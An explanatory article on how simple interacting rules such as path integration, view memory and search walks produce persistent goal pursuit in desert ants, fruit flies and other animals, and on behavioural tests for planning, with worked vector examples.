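# How simple interacting rules produce persistent goal pursuit in insects, robots, animals and people

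## What goal pursuit is and how to test for planning

Goal pursuit is behaviour that keeps bringing a system to the same end state from different starting points and after disturbances. Foraging insects, homing torpedoes, mobile robots and people all show it. Since at least the 1940s, biologists, engineers and philosophers have argued about what must happen inside a system to produce it. One answer is that the system plans a route before it moves. The other is that a few heuristics can interact to give the same result. A heuristic is a simple rule that links a situation to an action without comparing possible futures.

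A desert ant carrying food home across open sand can walk around a wide barrier and then head for its nest again. Schmidt, Collett, Dillier and colleagues (1992) studied such detours in *How desert ants cope with enforced detours on their way home*. They trained ants to forage 25 metres from the nest, caught each one as it started back, carried it to a test area and released it either 2 or 12 metres from a barrier across its homeward path. After the detour, the ants took almost exactly the direction expected if they had kept an accurate running estimate of the way home as they walked around the barrier.

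The ant gave up the straight line, went a longer way and came back on course. It could have done this without ever considering a route, so the detour doesn't show that the ant planned, even though it can look that way.

### Reaction, feedback, goal signal and lookahead

"Goal-directed" has two established meanings, which *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) separates. In the mid-twentieth-century debate about purpose in nature, an insect flying towards a light counted as goal-directed. Researchers on animal cognition use the term for behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the goal, and the insect is their standard example of behaviour that does not qualify. Goal pursuit is the broader notion and does not specify a mechanism. At least four mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, and people often confuse them.

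The simplest case is a reaction to a stimulus. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but the kick doesn't bring the leg closer to any end state. A frog's strike at a fly is a less clear case because it has a target. Once the strike has begun, though, it is probably too fast for the frog to correct using what it sees.

The frog example comes from Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which tied purpose to feedback. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work, which Pickering describes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* as an attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper focuses on behaviour controlled by its own error, the difference between the system's present state and the final state that counts as its goal. A target-seeking torpedo has such a goal, unlike a clock, which runs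 in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. Signals from the target keep correcting the torpedo's course, a process called negative feedback. A thermostat also uses negative feedback, turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

Feedback of this kind can fail by overcorrecting. If a machine chasing a moving light overshoots badly, the stronger correction sends it too far the other way, and its swings widen until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

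An old objection to explaining all goal pursuit as feedback from the goal is that the goal may not exist. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) credits this objection to the philosopher Israel Scheffler. People have searched for the Holy Grail, for example, and no signal from the Grail can have steered them. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming to a home stream that has dried up.

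In *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999) trained ants to find food at the end of a 15-metre channel. They then carried the ants from the feeder to flat, featureless ground some 70 metres away and released them one at a time, each with a biscuit crumb. The ants ran parallel to the channel, in the direction that would have led home from the feeder. After about 11 metres on average, they began searching for the nest in widening loops. There was no nest there, so no cue from it can have guided them.

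On the explanation that Collett and colleagues give, the ant adds up the direction and length of its steps to keep a running record of its position (path integration). It also stores a value of that record that stands for the goal. Write *g* for the stored goal position and *x* for the current one. The direction to travel is then the vector

*g* − *x*

and when the difference reaches zero, the ant has arrived as far as its own record goes. A stored state that works like *g* is a goal signal: an internal state that stands for where the system is heading and that the system compares with where it is now.

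There is no sharp line between feedback and a goal signal, since the setting on a thermostat's dial is already a very simple goal signal. But a thermostat can measure the temperature at every moment, while a homing ant gets no reading from the nest and has to keep track of both its goal and its current state itself.

Researchers long inferred goal signals mostly from behaviour, but in fruit flies they can now record one. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded neural activity in flies that walked on an air-cushioned ball and held a steady course relative to a bright bar. When the experimenters jumped the bar by 90 degrees, activity in one set of neurons also shifted by about 90 degrees, as a compass reading should. Activity in a second set, the FC2 neurons, did not shift, and the fly turned back to its old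 course. When the team used light to activate FC2 neurons at two separate places, the flies took up two headings 166 degrees apart on average, close to the 180 or so that the anatomy predicted. A third group of neurons receives both signals, and its output steers the fly left or right. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that when flies track a smell, FC2 activity points to the edge of the odour plume before the fly turns back to it, so the goal signal can also come before the movement.

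None of this is lookahead, which many authors call search or planning and which means comparing possible sequences of actions internally before acting. A car's route planner does look ahead. It uses a stored map to generate sequences of turns that end at the destination, adds up the travel time for each and selects the quickest before the car moves. An ant that computes *g* − *x* gets a single direction and has no alternative to compare it with.

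Prediction alone is not lookahead. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, but it can extrapolate the mouse's path without comparing alternatives for its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked the cat's behaviour above that of an amoeba, which merely follows its source. They also graded behaviour by how many paths an animal must foresee: one for the cat, two for somebody throwing a stone at a moving target.

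### Four tests

Lookahead happens inside a system, so to test for it, an outside observer needs situations where a system with lookahead would behave differently from one without it. Four such situations are useful for testing ants, robots and people.

1. Displacement. Move the system off its path, or start it somewhere new. Does it still reach the goal?
2. New obstacle. Put something in its way that it has never met. Does it get round at the first meeting?
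3. Dead end. Put it where an obstacle blocks every step towards the goal, so that escape requires moving away. Does it get out?
4. Changed goal or route. Make the goal worthless, or open a shorter way. Does the behaviour adjust at once?

The displacement test comes from philosophy, where the usual marks of goal-directedness are persistence (returning to course after a disturbance) and plasticity (finding the goal from different starting points). Lee and McShea measured persistence by how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. They measured plasticity by comparing how fast the system's path length grows with starting distance to how fast a straight path's would. They applied these measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a human following a heat gradient. A bacterium and a person can both score on the same scale,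 so a good score doesn't show that a system looks ahead. Even a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, and philosophers have struggled for decades to define goal-directedness in a way that excludes the ball.

Two heuristics are enough to get an ant around a simple new obstacle. The ant heads along *g* − *x*, and when something blocks that heading, it walks along the obstacle until the way is clear. Because the ant keeps updating its record of its position during the detour, *g* − *x* points home from wherever it comes out. The ant doesn't need to picture the barrier or compare its left and right ends. These two rules would produce the result that Schmidt and colleagues found, but so would planning the detour, so the result is weak evidence for either explanation.

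If the barrier is instead bent into a U with its open side facing the ant, the vector *g* − *x* points into the closed end. The ant slides along the wall to a corner, where the only open way leads away from the nest, and following *g* − *x* turns it round again. To get out, it has to move farther from the nest for a while.

Psychologists have long taken success at detour tasks as a sign of something beyond instinct. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, trace the idea to the start of the twentieth century. Leonard Hobhouse tested dogs that could see their owner through a window but had to go round by the door to reach them. Edward Thorndike put wire or glass barriers in front of chickens and fish. Both reasoned that innate mechanisms alone would send the animal straight at the visible goal. Wolfgang Köhler, who tested chimpanzees, dogs and chickens,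 went further and attributed success to insight, because he thought an animal must perceive the whole problem before it can solve it. *A Comparison of Detour Behaviors in Some Marine and Freshwater Fish Species* still includes route planning among the abilities a detour requires.

A system can move away from its goal to escape a dead end without planning. It can wander in wider and wider loops until it happens on the opening, or follow the wall wherever it leads. It can also learn to turn away. Wystrach, Buehlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Aversive and Memory Trace Learning during Route Navigation in Desert Ants*, found that after falling into a trap, ants came to associate the views just before it with the bad outcome, and on later trips those views made them turn away from the goal direction. This response requires no comparison of routes.

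Failing the dead-end test is also ambiguous. Köhler's dogs had great trouble with a small wire fence when something they badly wanted lay directly behind it. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* describes the dog pushing at the fence repeatedly, although every possible detour was in plain view. The dog may have had trouble holding back, which could also happen to an animal that can look ahead. The test is most informative when a system gets out promptly on its first encounter and takes the shorter of two exits that it could see beforehand.

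The fourth test is whether behaviour depends on what it currently leads to. Okasha describes a criterion from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In a devaluation test, a rat learns to press a lever for food and is then conditioned to dislike that food. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. Timing matters because a heuristic built up by reward will also fade, but only after the rat has pressed and found the outcome bad. An animal that stops before any such experience must be connecting the action with its outcome in some other way.

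The spatial version of this test is to open a shorter route, and the results can be mixed. In *Desert Ants Learn to Avoid Pitfall Traps While Foraging*, Bar, Marom and colleagues (2022) removed pits from the ants' route to food. The ants changed their behaviour quickly, but their paths were still longer than expected.

Passing the fourth test is good evidence against pure habit but weaker evidence for lookahead. A rat could store one link from lever to food and another from food to disgust, and stop pressing without comparing two courses of action. Whether following that short chain counts as lookahead depends partly on how one defines lookahead. Okasha doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioural criteria, because the connection between inner representation and outward behaviour is too indirect. A similar dispute has begun over AI systems, where Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness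 is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Where researchers can look inside a system, as they did with the fly, they should give that evidence more weight than another behavioural success.

### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself forever

Observers can credit a system with too much, but many people have the opposite intuition about insects. They expect an insect to prove purely mechanical if it is disturbed in the right way. The usual example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She brings a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects again. This reportedly happened forty times on one occasion. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish"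 for this kind of mindless routine, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for some thirty years.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote back to the original observations. Dennett and Hofstadter both took it from the engineer Dean Wooldridge, Dennett from a 1963 book and Hofstadter from a 1968 book with almost the same wording. Wooldridge's source was probably a 1931 popular biology book, but he left out its mention, in the same paragraph, of an American *Sphex* that dragged her prey straight in after a number of trials. The French naturalist Henri Fabre first reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but his results varied between colonies. In one, every wasp he tried kept repeating the inspection. In another, some distance away, the first wasp gave it up after two or three rounds, and her neighbours eventually did the same.

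Later observers found the same variation. George and Elizabeth Peckham's wasp broke the routine after four displacements of its prey on each of two days and after seven on another. Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from a related species, and Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from a third. In the largest trial Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps with 15 displacements each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine by dragging the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

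The repetition may also serve a purpose. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily jam in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Repetition in this one step is also a poor guide to the rest of a wasp's behaviour. Baerends's wasps looked after several nests at a time, and they used a single inspection of each nest to adjust how many caterpillars to bring for the rest of that day and even the next.

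The wasps that broke out of the loop were not necessarily planning. A heuristic that weakens each time it runs without result would also end the loop after a few rounds, and these counts are consistent with that explanation. The counts do show that one wasp's persistence is not enough to judge the whole genus. When Brockmann retested fourteen of her wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

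## How a desert ant finds its nest

A desert ant uses three main rules to find its nest. The displaced ants in Collett and colleagues' experiment followed two of them when they ran to where the nest should have been and then searched for it in widening loops. The third rule relies on remembered views, which the ants couldn't use on that featureless ground. *The architecture of the desert ant's navigational toolkit* (Wehner, 2008) proposes that each rule is quite rigid by itself and that the ant's flexibility comes from how the rules interact. Researchers have tested this by moving ants so that they have the information needed for one rule but not the others.

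### Path integration

Path integration needs a direction and a distance for every step. Ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* get direction mainly from the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance mostly by counting strides. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) lists wind and the earth's magnetic field as further compasses, and the flow of the scene past the eyes as a second measure of distance. The ants don't count distance they walk without a direction. Wehner describes ants trained in a tunnel with some stretches roofed over. When they were later tested in a fully open tunnel, they searched at a distance that matched only the stretches where they had seen the sky.

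Write *s* for the length of a step and *θ* for its heading, measured anticlockwise from east. Split the ant's position record *x* into an eastward part *e* and a northward part *n*, both zero when the ant leaves the nest. Each step replaces them with

*e* + *s* cos *θ* and *n* + *s* sin *θ*

The home vector is the negative of the running total, (−*e*, −*n*). This is the same *g* − *x* as before, with *g* set to zero because the count began at the nest. An outward trip with three straight legs works out like this:

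| Leg | Length | Heading | Change in *e* | Change in *n* | Running total (*e*, *n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m | 0° | +8.00 | 0 | (8.00, 0) |
| 2 | 6 m | 60° | +3.00 | +5.20 | (11.00, 5.20) |
| 3 | 5 m | 150° | −4.33 | +2.50 | (6.67, 7.70) |

The home vector is (−6.67, −7.70), about 10.2 metres long and pointing roughly south-west. The ant has walked 19 metres, but to get back it needs to remember only two numbers, not its route. When it finds food, it also stores a copy of the total, so on the next trip it can run the same rule with *g* set to the food site.

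Every step adds a small error, which summing the steps does not remove. *A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* represents this with an error term at each step. Some errors are systematic. Wehner reports that ants whose outward path turned mostly to one side head home in a direction that deviates from the true one. Lee and Kim (2013) note in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration* that ants underestimate how far they have travelled, and by more on longer trips.

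Path integration also can't detect when an ant has been carried. Voegeli and colleagues describe experimenters taking a *Cataglyphis fortis* ant from the feeder straight to its own nest entrance. Although the ant can smell the nest and its nestmates are running in and out, it hurries away in the feeder-to-nest direction until it has run the full length of its home vector. The vector resets only once the ant is inside the nest.

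Practice doesn't fully correct this. In another experiment that Voegeli and colleagues describe, ants walked to a feeder, and the experimenters always moved them to a nearby release point before they headed home. Even after dozens of trips, the ants hadn't learned the direct way back from there. They did shift their home vector by some angle, but their food vector shifted by the same angle, although the food hadn't moved. The ant seems to store a single vector that it reverses, and to have no way of correcting one direction without making the other wrong.

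### View memory

Ants can make up for these errors by sight. They behave as if they store flat snapshots of the scene from particular places, then move to make their current view more like a stored one. Wehner adds that a view can be tied to a movement command, so that recognising it sends the ant in a certain direction. Both methods give the ant a heading. A snapshot doesn't record absolute distances or show where the ant is on a larger map.

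To test view memory alone, experimenters remove the home vector by letting an ant walk almost all the way home, which reduces the vector to about zero. They then catch the ant and carry it back to the start. *CATER*, which presents a system for tracking animals and reconstructing their surroundings, reports this test on ants that had come home from a feeding site only twice. All 14 searched at first, then found and retraced their homeward path. These ants don't lay chemical trails that could have guided them.

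Ants begin collecting views before they have any food to carry home. *Coming home* describes the learning walks of *Myrmecia croslandi*, an ant that loops around the entrance when it first leaves the nest. It repeatedly turns to face the nest and then the opposite way, which gives it the chance to store views to head for and views to turn away from. Learning walks fit fairly well with what psychologists call latent learning, in which an animal picks up information without a reward and uses it later. But the ant could be learning only links from views to directions, so latent learning here doesn't imply a map.

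Researchers haven't fully explained how view memory works, even on familiar ground. An ant that strays from its route can head back towards it, and *Ant visual route navigation* treats this as a problem for models in which a view gives the ant only a direction to face. One possible solution is that the ant searches until the view becomes more familiar and then surges ahead, much as insects do when they track a smell.

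### The search walk

When the home vector has run out and no view helps the ant find its nest, it starts its search walk. *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* reports that the ant walks in widening loops and occasionally returns to its starting point. These loops might suggest that the ant has a stored search pattern.

*No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes a simulated ant that produces a similar pattern without a rule for walking loops. Near the end of the home vector, a random process takes over the steering and changes the heading a little at every step, with a bias to one side. Path integration continues, so the home vector grows again as the ant drifts off. As the vector lengthens, the random process gets less weight, until path integration turns the ant back towards the centre. The simulated searches resembled those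 of real ants in how the distance from the centre changed over time and in how densely they covered the ground. The return to the centre came from the interaction between path integration and the random process, but Cruse and Wehner programmed the widening of the search directly, by letting the random process act over a longer range as the search went on.

The search walk depends on being centred near the nest. It can make up for the small errors of path integration, but an ant that has been moved a long way will circle a spot where there is no nest until it happens to meet something familiar.

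### How the rules combine

More than one of the three rules can operate at once. Wehner describes ants that learned to run home through a channel lined with black pillars. Experimenters caught them at various stages of the journey and moved them to a parallel channel with no pillars. The distances they ran there showed that the ants had kept updating their path integration even while they steered by the pillars.

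What if the vector and the panorama disagree? According to *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, ants of at least three desert species then take a heading in between. A weighted sum gives this result. Let **v** be an arrow of length one along the home vector, and **m** an arrow of length one in the direction that the views suggest. The ant heads along

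*w*₁**v** + *w*₂**m**

If **m** points 60 degrees to the left of **v**, equal weights produce a heading 30 degrees to the left. Doubling the weight on the views moves the heading to about 41 degrees left. This is arbitration by blending. The sum combines one heading from each rule without any evaluation of where those headings would lead.

The ant seems to weight each source by its reliability. Sun, Yue and Mangan note in *How the insect central complex could coordinate multimodal navigation* (2021) that ants appear to give path integration more influence when the home vector is long. This makes sense because a small error in the ant's estimate of its position hardly changes the estimated direction of a nest 50 metres away, but can reverse it when the nest is half a metre away.

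Species also differ in how much they rely on path integration and on views. *Backtracking behaviour in lost ants* (Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) compares *Melophorus bagoti*, which lives among trees and grass tussocks in central Australia, with the salt-pan ant *C. fortis*. *M. bagoti* relies more on views. In the rainforest ant *Gigantiops destructor*, which lives under a canopy that hides most of the sky, path integration has very little influence, even when experimenters release the ant in the open.

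### Backtracking

In 2013, Wystrach and colleagues found a behaviour that requires a more direct connection between the rules than earlier results did. Those results could be explained by separate modules whose outputs met only at the point of movement. The researchers trained *M. bagoti* ants to visit a feeder 8 or 16 metres from the nest, caught them on the way home and released them on unfamiliar ground at least 50 metres away. They then recorded each ant's heading after 60 centimetres.

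Ants caught just before entering their nest and then released set off in the compass direction opposite to the route they had just walked, and continued for about two metres before they began to search. They had no home vector left, so they should have started searching immediately, in no particular direction. Ants that had picked up food right beside the nest, and so had walked no route, showed no common direction, which suggests that nothing about the release site drew the others. When the homeward route had a bend in it, the ants reversed the direction of the last leg rather than heading for the feeder.

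The team then varied how much home vector an ant had left and what it had seen just before its capture.

| What the ant had done before release | Home vector left | Last familiar surroundings | Heading on unfamiliar ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught 4 or 8 m before the nest | 4 or 8 m | Route or feeder | Along the home vector |
| Caught 2 m before the nest | 2 m | Route, nearer the nest | No common direction |
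| Caught 1 m before the nest | 1 m | Close to the nest | Backtracked |
| Ran the first half of the route twice | None | Middle of the route | No common direction |
| Ran the first half twice, then spent 3–5 seconds near the nest | None | Close to the nest | Backtracked |
| Ran only the second half | 4 m | Close to the nest | Along the home vector |

Ants backtracked if they had spent a few seconds near the nest, and otherwise headed in random directions. The view was gone by the time they backtracked, so an ant must keep some memory of its current trip. That memory must also reach the separate system that stores the direction of the last leg. The ant needn't know that it was at the nest, though. Wystrach and colleagues suggest that views near the nest are the most familiar, because the ant has seen them most often, and that the ant remembers how familiar the recent scene was.

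An ant that is nearly home but recognises nothing has probably gone too far, and the ground it knows best is behind it. It can backtrack without working this out, by following a rule with a few conditions that vary with the way its species lives. *Combining social and private information* reports that the harvester ant *V. pergandei*, which follows scent trails and doesn't rely on landmarks, backtracks when its home vector is near zero and it has lost the trail. *Formica obscuripes* uses both trails and views, and it backtracks only if the trail is missing and the scene is unfamiliar. *Multimodal interactions in insect navigation* adds that, in conditions that make *M. bagoti* backtrack, ants from featureless ground set off in a random direction.

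### The steering circuit in the fly brain

All of these rules produce a heading, and the insect still has to turn towards it. The best evidence on how it does so comes from fruit flies. Mussells Pires and colleagues worked out how the cells that receive both the compass heading, *H*, and the FC2 goal heading, *G*, convert them into a turn. There are 24 of these cells, called PFL3, and half promote right turns and half left turns. Each PFL3 cell has a heading *H*₀ and a goal *G*₀ to which it responds most strongly. Its firing rate is

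*f*( cos(*H* − *H*₀) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*₀) )

where *d* is the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input, and *f* is a curve that gets steeper as its input rises. This formula fitted the average recorded firing rates closely (*R*² = 0.95). The turn command is the total activity of the right-turn cells minus that of the left-turn cells.

The steering depends on *f* being curved. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) points out that if *f* were a straight line, the goal could not affect the turn. Both sides receive the same goal input, so it would cancel in the subtraction.

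Squaring is a simple stand-in for the real curve and shows what the bend achieves. The square of a sum contains the product of its two terms, here a heading term multiplied by a goal term. Added up over cells whose preferences cover the full circle, these products depend only on the difference between *H* and *G*. In Westeinde and colleagues' model, the heading input to the two groups of cells is shifted by 67.5 degrees in opposite directions. With angles measured clockwise, and leaving out a baseline and a scale that both sides share, the totals are

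right: cos(*H* − *G* + 67.5°)

left: cos(*H* − *G* − 67.5°)

The difference between the two sides is proportional to sin(*G* − *H*). A fly facing 30 degrees to the left of its goal gets 0.79 on the right and −0.13 on the left, so it turns right. When it faces the goal, both sides give 0.38 and it goes straight.

Both sides also balance when the fly faces exactly away from its goal, so with these cells alone it might get stuck there. But Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turn fast in that position. Another cell type, PFL2, is most active when a fly faces away from its goal. When the team artificially activated PFL2 cells, flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and any that had been walking forwards stepped back.

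Two further experiments suggest that PFL3 cells steer the fly. In the first, Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated the cells' endings on one side of the brain, and the flies turned towards that side in most trials. The second was a memory task. A fly faced into a steady wind for 30 seconds, then the wind stopped and the bar that served as its landmark jumped by 180 degrees. Flies typically turned back to the direction from which the wind had come. They were less accurate when the team had blocked the output of some PFL3 cells.

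An insect brain can therefore hold a goal explicitly, and the fly can keep steering by that goal after the wind that set it has stopped. But the circuit takes one heading and one goal and produces one turn, and nothing known about it amounts to lookahead. Active FC2 cells seem to suppress less active ones, perhaps so that the fly has only one goal direction at a time. The fly arguably meets Okasha's stricter standard, a mental representation of the goal, without comparing routes. Westeinde and colleagues leave open how goals enter the circuit, and dozens of other cell types could store them, so these recordings can't rule out lookahead upstream.

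The fly's goal in these experiments is a direction, but an ant returning to its nest also needs a distance. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* describes a model that stores both in one wave of activity across columns of neurons. The position of the wave gives the direction home, and its height gives the distance. The central complex is a brain region that contains the fly's steering circuit and is similar across insects. Sun and colleagues simulated it with extra circuits that combine path integration with smell and wind, and their simulated ants returned home along paths much like those of real ants. This makes it plausible that ants steer the same way flies do, but the recordings are from flies.

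### Shortcuts without a map

Path integration gives every site an ant visits a position relative to the nest. If the ant could combine those positions freely, it would have a cognitive map, a single layout of its terrain from which it could work out the way between any two places. Researchers have argued for decades over whether insects have such maps, most fiercely about honeybees. The usual evidence for a map is a novel shortcut, a straight path between two familiar places that the animal has never travelled before.

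Desert ants can do this. Voegeli and colleagues trained *Cataglyphis* ants to walk from the nest to two feeders, A and B, in separate channels 45 degrees apart. Feeder A was 4.5 metres from the nest and feeder B was 5.7 metres away. After ten training runs, an ant walked to A and found the feeder gone. It could continue only along a new channel that ran to both sides, and B's position was 4.1 metres away in one of those directions. The channel walls hid every landmark.

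Of 60 trained ants, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side. Ants that knew only feeder A split almost evenly, eight to one side and nine to the other. A third of the trained ants still started on the wrong side, so the first turns are not overwhelming evidence. The later searches are more convincing because they spread towards B and peaked too near or too far, as the team predicted from a compass error known to occur when ants see only a strip of sky.

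Cruse and Wehner had already shown why a shortcut like this needs no map. If the *e* axis points towards A, feeder A is at (4.5, 0) and feeder B is at (4.03, 4.03). When an ant has walked to A, its record of its own position, *x*, is (4.5, 0). If it finds no food there, its drive to visit A weakens and the drive to visit B takes over, which changes *g* to (4.03, 4.03). Now *g* − *x* is (−0.47, 4.03), an arrow about 4.1 metres long that points at B. The ant gets *x* from its own walk, so it doesn't have to subtract one remembered place from another.

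The ant partly passes the fourth test, in which the goal changes. After finding site A empty, it gives up on A and takes an untried route to another site, which it can do without lookahead. The pass is only partial because, in a true devaluation test, the ant would have to give up on A without first finding it empty.

Cruse and Wehner built the rest of their simulated insect on the same principle. Each memory of a food vector, a landmark on the route or the look of the nest is a separate element. An element outputs a heading only if its cue is present and the insect is in the matching state, such as "outbound, to feeder A". The elements inhibit one another, usually until one dominates, and a weighted sum of their outputs sets the course. No element has access to another's memory. The simulated insect travelled to and from two feeders, took the shortcut, and reproduced flights of displaced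 honeybees that other researchers had attributed to a mental map.

Experiments on real routes are also consistent with ants navigating without a map. Wehner's group found that when an ant's outward and homeward paths differ, views from the homeward path trigger homing but views from the outward path don't. An ant with a map should be able to use both. Ants can also learn several routes and follow each in the right sequence, but Wehner sees no indication that they know the angles between the routes. He also argues that path integration would give a map poor coordinates. One-sided detours distort the ant's record of its travel, so the position it assigns to a site depends partly on how it got there.

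The simulation shows that simple parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that real ants have no map. Cruse and Wehner switched memories on and off by hand instead of simulating learning, and they chose the landmarks' directions so that the simulated ant would normally come across the next one. Their design is also too strict in two ways. Any landmark the simulated ant recognises shuts off path integration completely, whereas real ants compromise between the two. The design also passes no information between systems, though backtracking shows that real ants do. It would be easy to loosen both restrictions without adding a map.

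Cruse and Wehner also proposed an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. The experimenter would catch an ant that knows both feeders just as it leaves the nest, while its position record is still zero, and carry it to A when there is no food there. If the ant has a map and recognises where it is, it should head for B. If it works like the simulation, it will follow the full nest-to-B vector from A, and with Voegeli and colleagues' distances it would miss B by 4.5 metres. Voegeli and colleagues' ants had walked to A, so both explanations predict the shortcut they took.

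## What ants do when the way home is blocked

An ant that has walked round a barrier needs a new course to its nest. Schmidt and colleagues designed their detour experiment to test whether ants find that course by adding up their steps on the way home as well as on the way out. An ant that only held the compass direction it took at the feeder would return to that direction after the barrier and walk past the nest. If it kept updating its position, it would head for the nest instead.

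The size of the correction follows from *g* − *x*. If the nest is 25 metres due north of the feeder and serves as the zero point, the ant starts at *x* = (0, −25). It walks 12 metres north, meets a barrier and goes 3 metres east to get round it (the 3 metres are just an example). Its record is now (3, −13), so *g* − *x* is (−3, 13). The nest is 13 metres north and 3 metres west, so the course home has turned about 13 degrees to the west (the angle whose tangent is 3/13). If the barrier were only 2 metres from the start, the same sidestep would change the course by about 7 degrees.

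The real ants' courses fitted this kind of correction, which needs no planned route.

### A trap across the route

The home vector stores nothing about the obstacle, so on its own it would lead the ant into the same place on every trip. Wystrach and colleagues used a hidden pit to test whether ants can learn to avoid such a place. Their *Melophorus bagoti* ants walked to a feeder 5 metres away through a raised channel and came home over open ground. After a day of these trips, the team uncovered a trench halfway along the route home, 2 metres long, 10 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres deep. The ants couldn't see the trench from outside, and from inside they could see only sky. The walls were slippery, twigs got in their way, and the only exit was a board 20 centimetres wide leading up on the nest side. Ants took from one minute to tens of minutes to get out. The team repeated the experiment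 with *Cataglyphis fortis*, using an 8-metre route and a 4-metre trench.

None of the 30 ants avoided the trap on the first trip. After 24 hours, 4 of 14 *M. bagoti* and 13 of 47 *C. fortis* walked round it. Ants that had begun foraging with the trap in place avoided it about as often (5 of 15), so the detour doesn't depend on having an older route to modify.

More than two thirds of the ants never made the detour, but many of these learned another way to reach the exit board. Some jumped straight onto it, while others fell in at the same spot each time and hurried to it. The researchers had the impression that ants which first fell in near the board were more likely to develop this second habit. Some ants didn't improve at all, perhaps because they had made too few trips.

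Ants that had avoided the trap did not need their home vector to avoid it again. The team took *C. fortis* ants that had just used up the vector and put them back at the feeder. All 12 that had walked round the trap on the previous run did so again. Of the 13 that had fallen in, only 2 avoided it this time.

The team also covered the trap again and tested six *M. bagoti* that had learned the detour. Five still took it, whereas only 1 of 20 ants had taken such a path before the trap was opened. The detour therefore depends on memory, not on noticing the trap. But this is weak evidence against planning, because the trap was invisible whether open or covered, so an ant that remembered a pit and planned a way round it would also have kept detouring.

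### How a familiar view becomes aversive

The ants' hesitations are the best clue to the mechanism. A desert ant that is unsure of its direction stops and turns on the spot, which researchers call scanning. On the trip that ended in their first fall, 40% of the ants scanned at least once before reaching the trap. On the next trip 80% did, and the median rose from zero scans to two. Just after climbing out, however, the ants ran home with no extra scanning to study the place where they had been trapped, so they must have learned from views they had seen before the fall.

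Wystrach and colleagues propose the following sequence:

1. Each view on the way home activates its own set of cells in the mushroom bodies, the part of the insect brain that probably stores route views. These cells keep a trace of their activity for at least a few seconds.
2. Being trapped activates neurons that release dopamine. The dopamine weakens the connections from the recently active cells to neurons that promote moving forward. Connections to neurons that promote turning away stay as they were.
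3. On the next trip, the same views make the ant hesitate or turn aside.
4. If its turns take it past the end of the trap, it sees new views and then gets home. This success reinforces the new views, and the ant repeats the path.

Psychologists call this trace conditioning, because the cue has ended before the punishment starts. The scanning fits the sequence well, but the neural wiring is inferred from work on other insects. The reward in the last step is also unclear, and could be reaching the nest or running down the home vector. The sequence doesn't require the ant to store the trap's position or length, or to compare the routes around its two ends.

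Freas, Wystrach and colleagues (2022) followed the learning trip by trip in *Aversive view memories and risk perception in navigating ants*. They repeatedly caught *Cataglyphis velox* ants at a fixed point on the way home and held each one for 300 seconds in a vial stuffed with grass. On the first trip the ants didn't hesitate before that point. By the eleventh they stopped or scanned about 14 times on average. In a second experiment, ants spent 300 seconds in the vial at one site and 15 seconds at another. Hesitation rose clearly after two captures at the 300-second site and after six at the 15-second site.

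One number per view would be enough to produce this pattern. Call it *V*, and let *r* be how bad the latest outcome was. After each trip, the ant replaces *V* with

*V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

where *a* is a fraction that sets the speed of learning. Freas and colleagues suggest that the mushroom bodies follow a rule of this type, in which the difference between the expected and the actual outcome drives learning. At a site where the team held ants for either 1 or 300 seconds at random, hesitation tended to rise after a long hold and fall after a short one.

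The ants hesitated less at this unpredictable site than at one where the hold was always 150 seconds, although the average hold was about the same. This makes sense if *r* grows with the logarithm of the time. The average of ln 1 and ln 300 is about 2.85, which is the logarithm of 17 seconds, so the unpredictable site should have the same effect as a steady 17-second hold. A curve fitted to the other hold times predicted 3.8 hesitations for 17 seconds and 8.5 for 150 seconds. The ants averaged 3.3, much closer to the prediction for 17 seconds, although the curve can't be right for very short holds, since it gives a negative number of hesitations at 1 second.

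When the captures stopped, the ants' hesitation returned to its starting level after three harmless passes. Barriers had funnelled them through the capture site, so they inevitably learned it was now safe. An ant that walks around a trap doesn't learn this, which may be why ants in the pit experiment kept detouring after the pit was gone.

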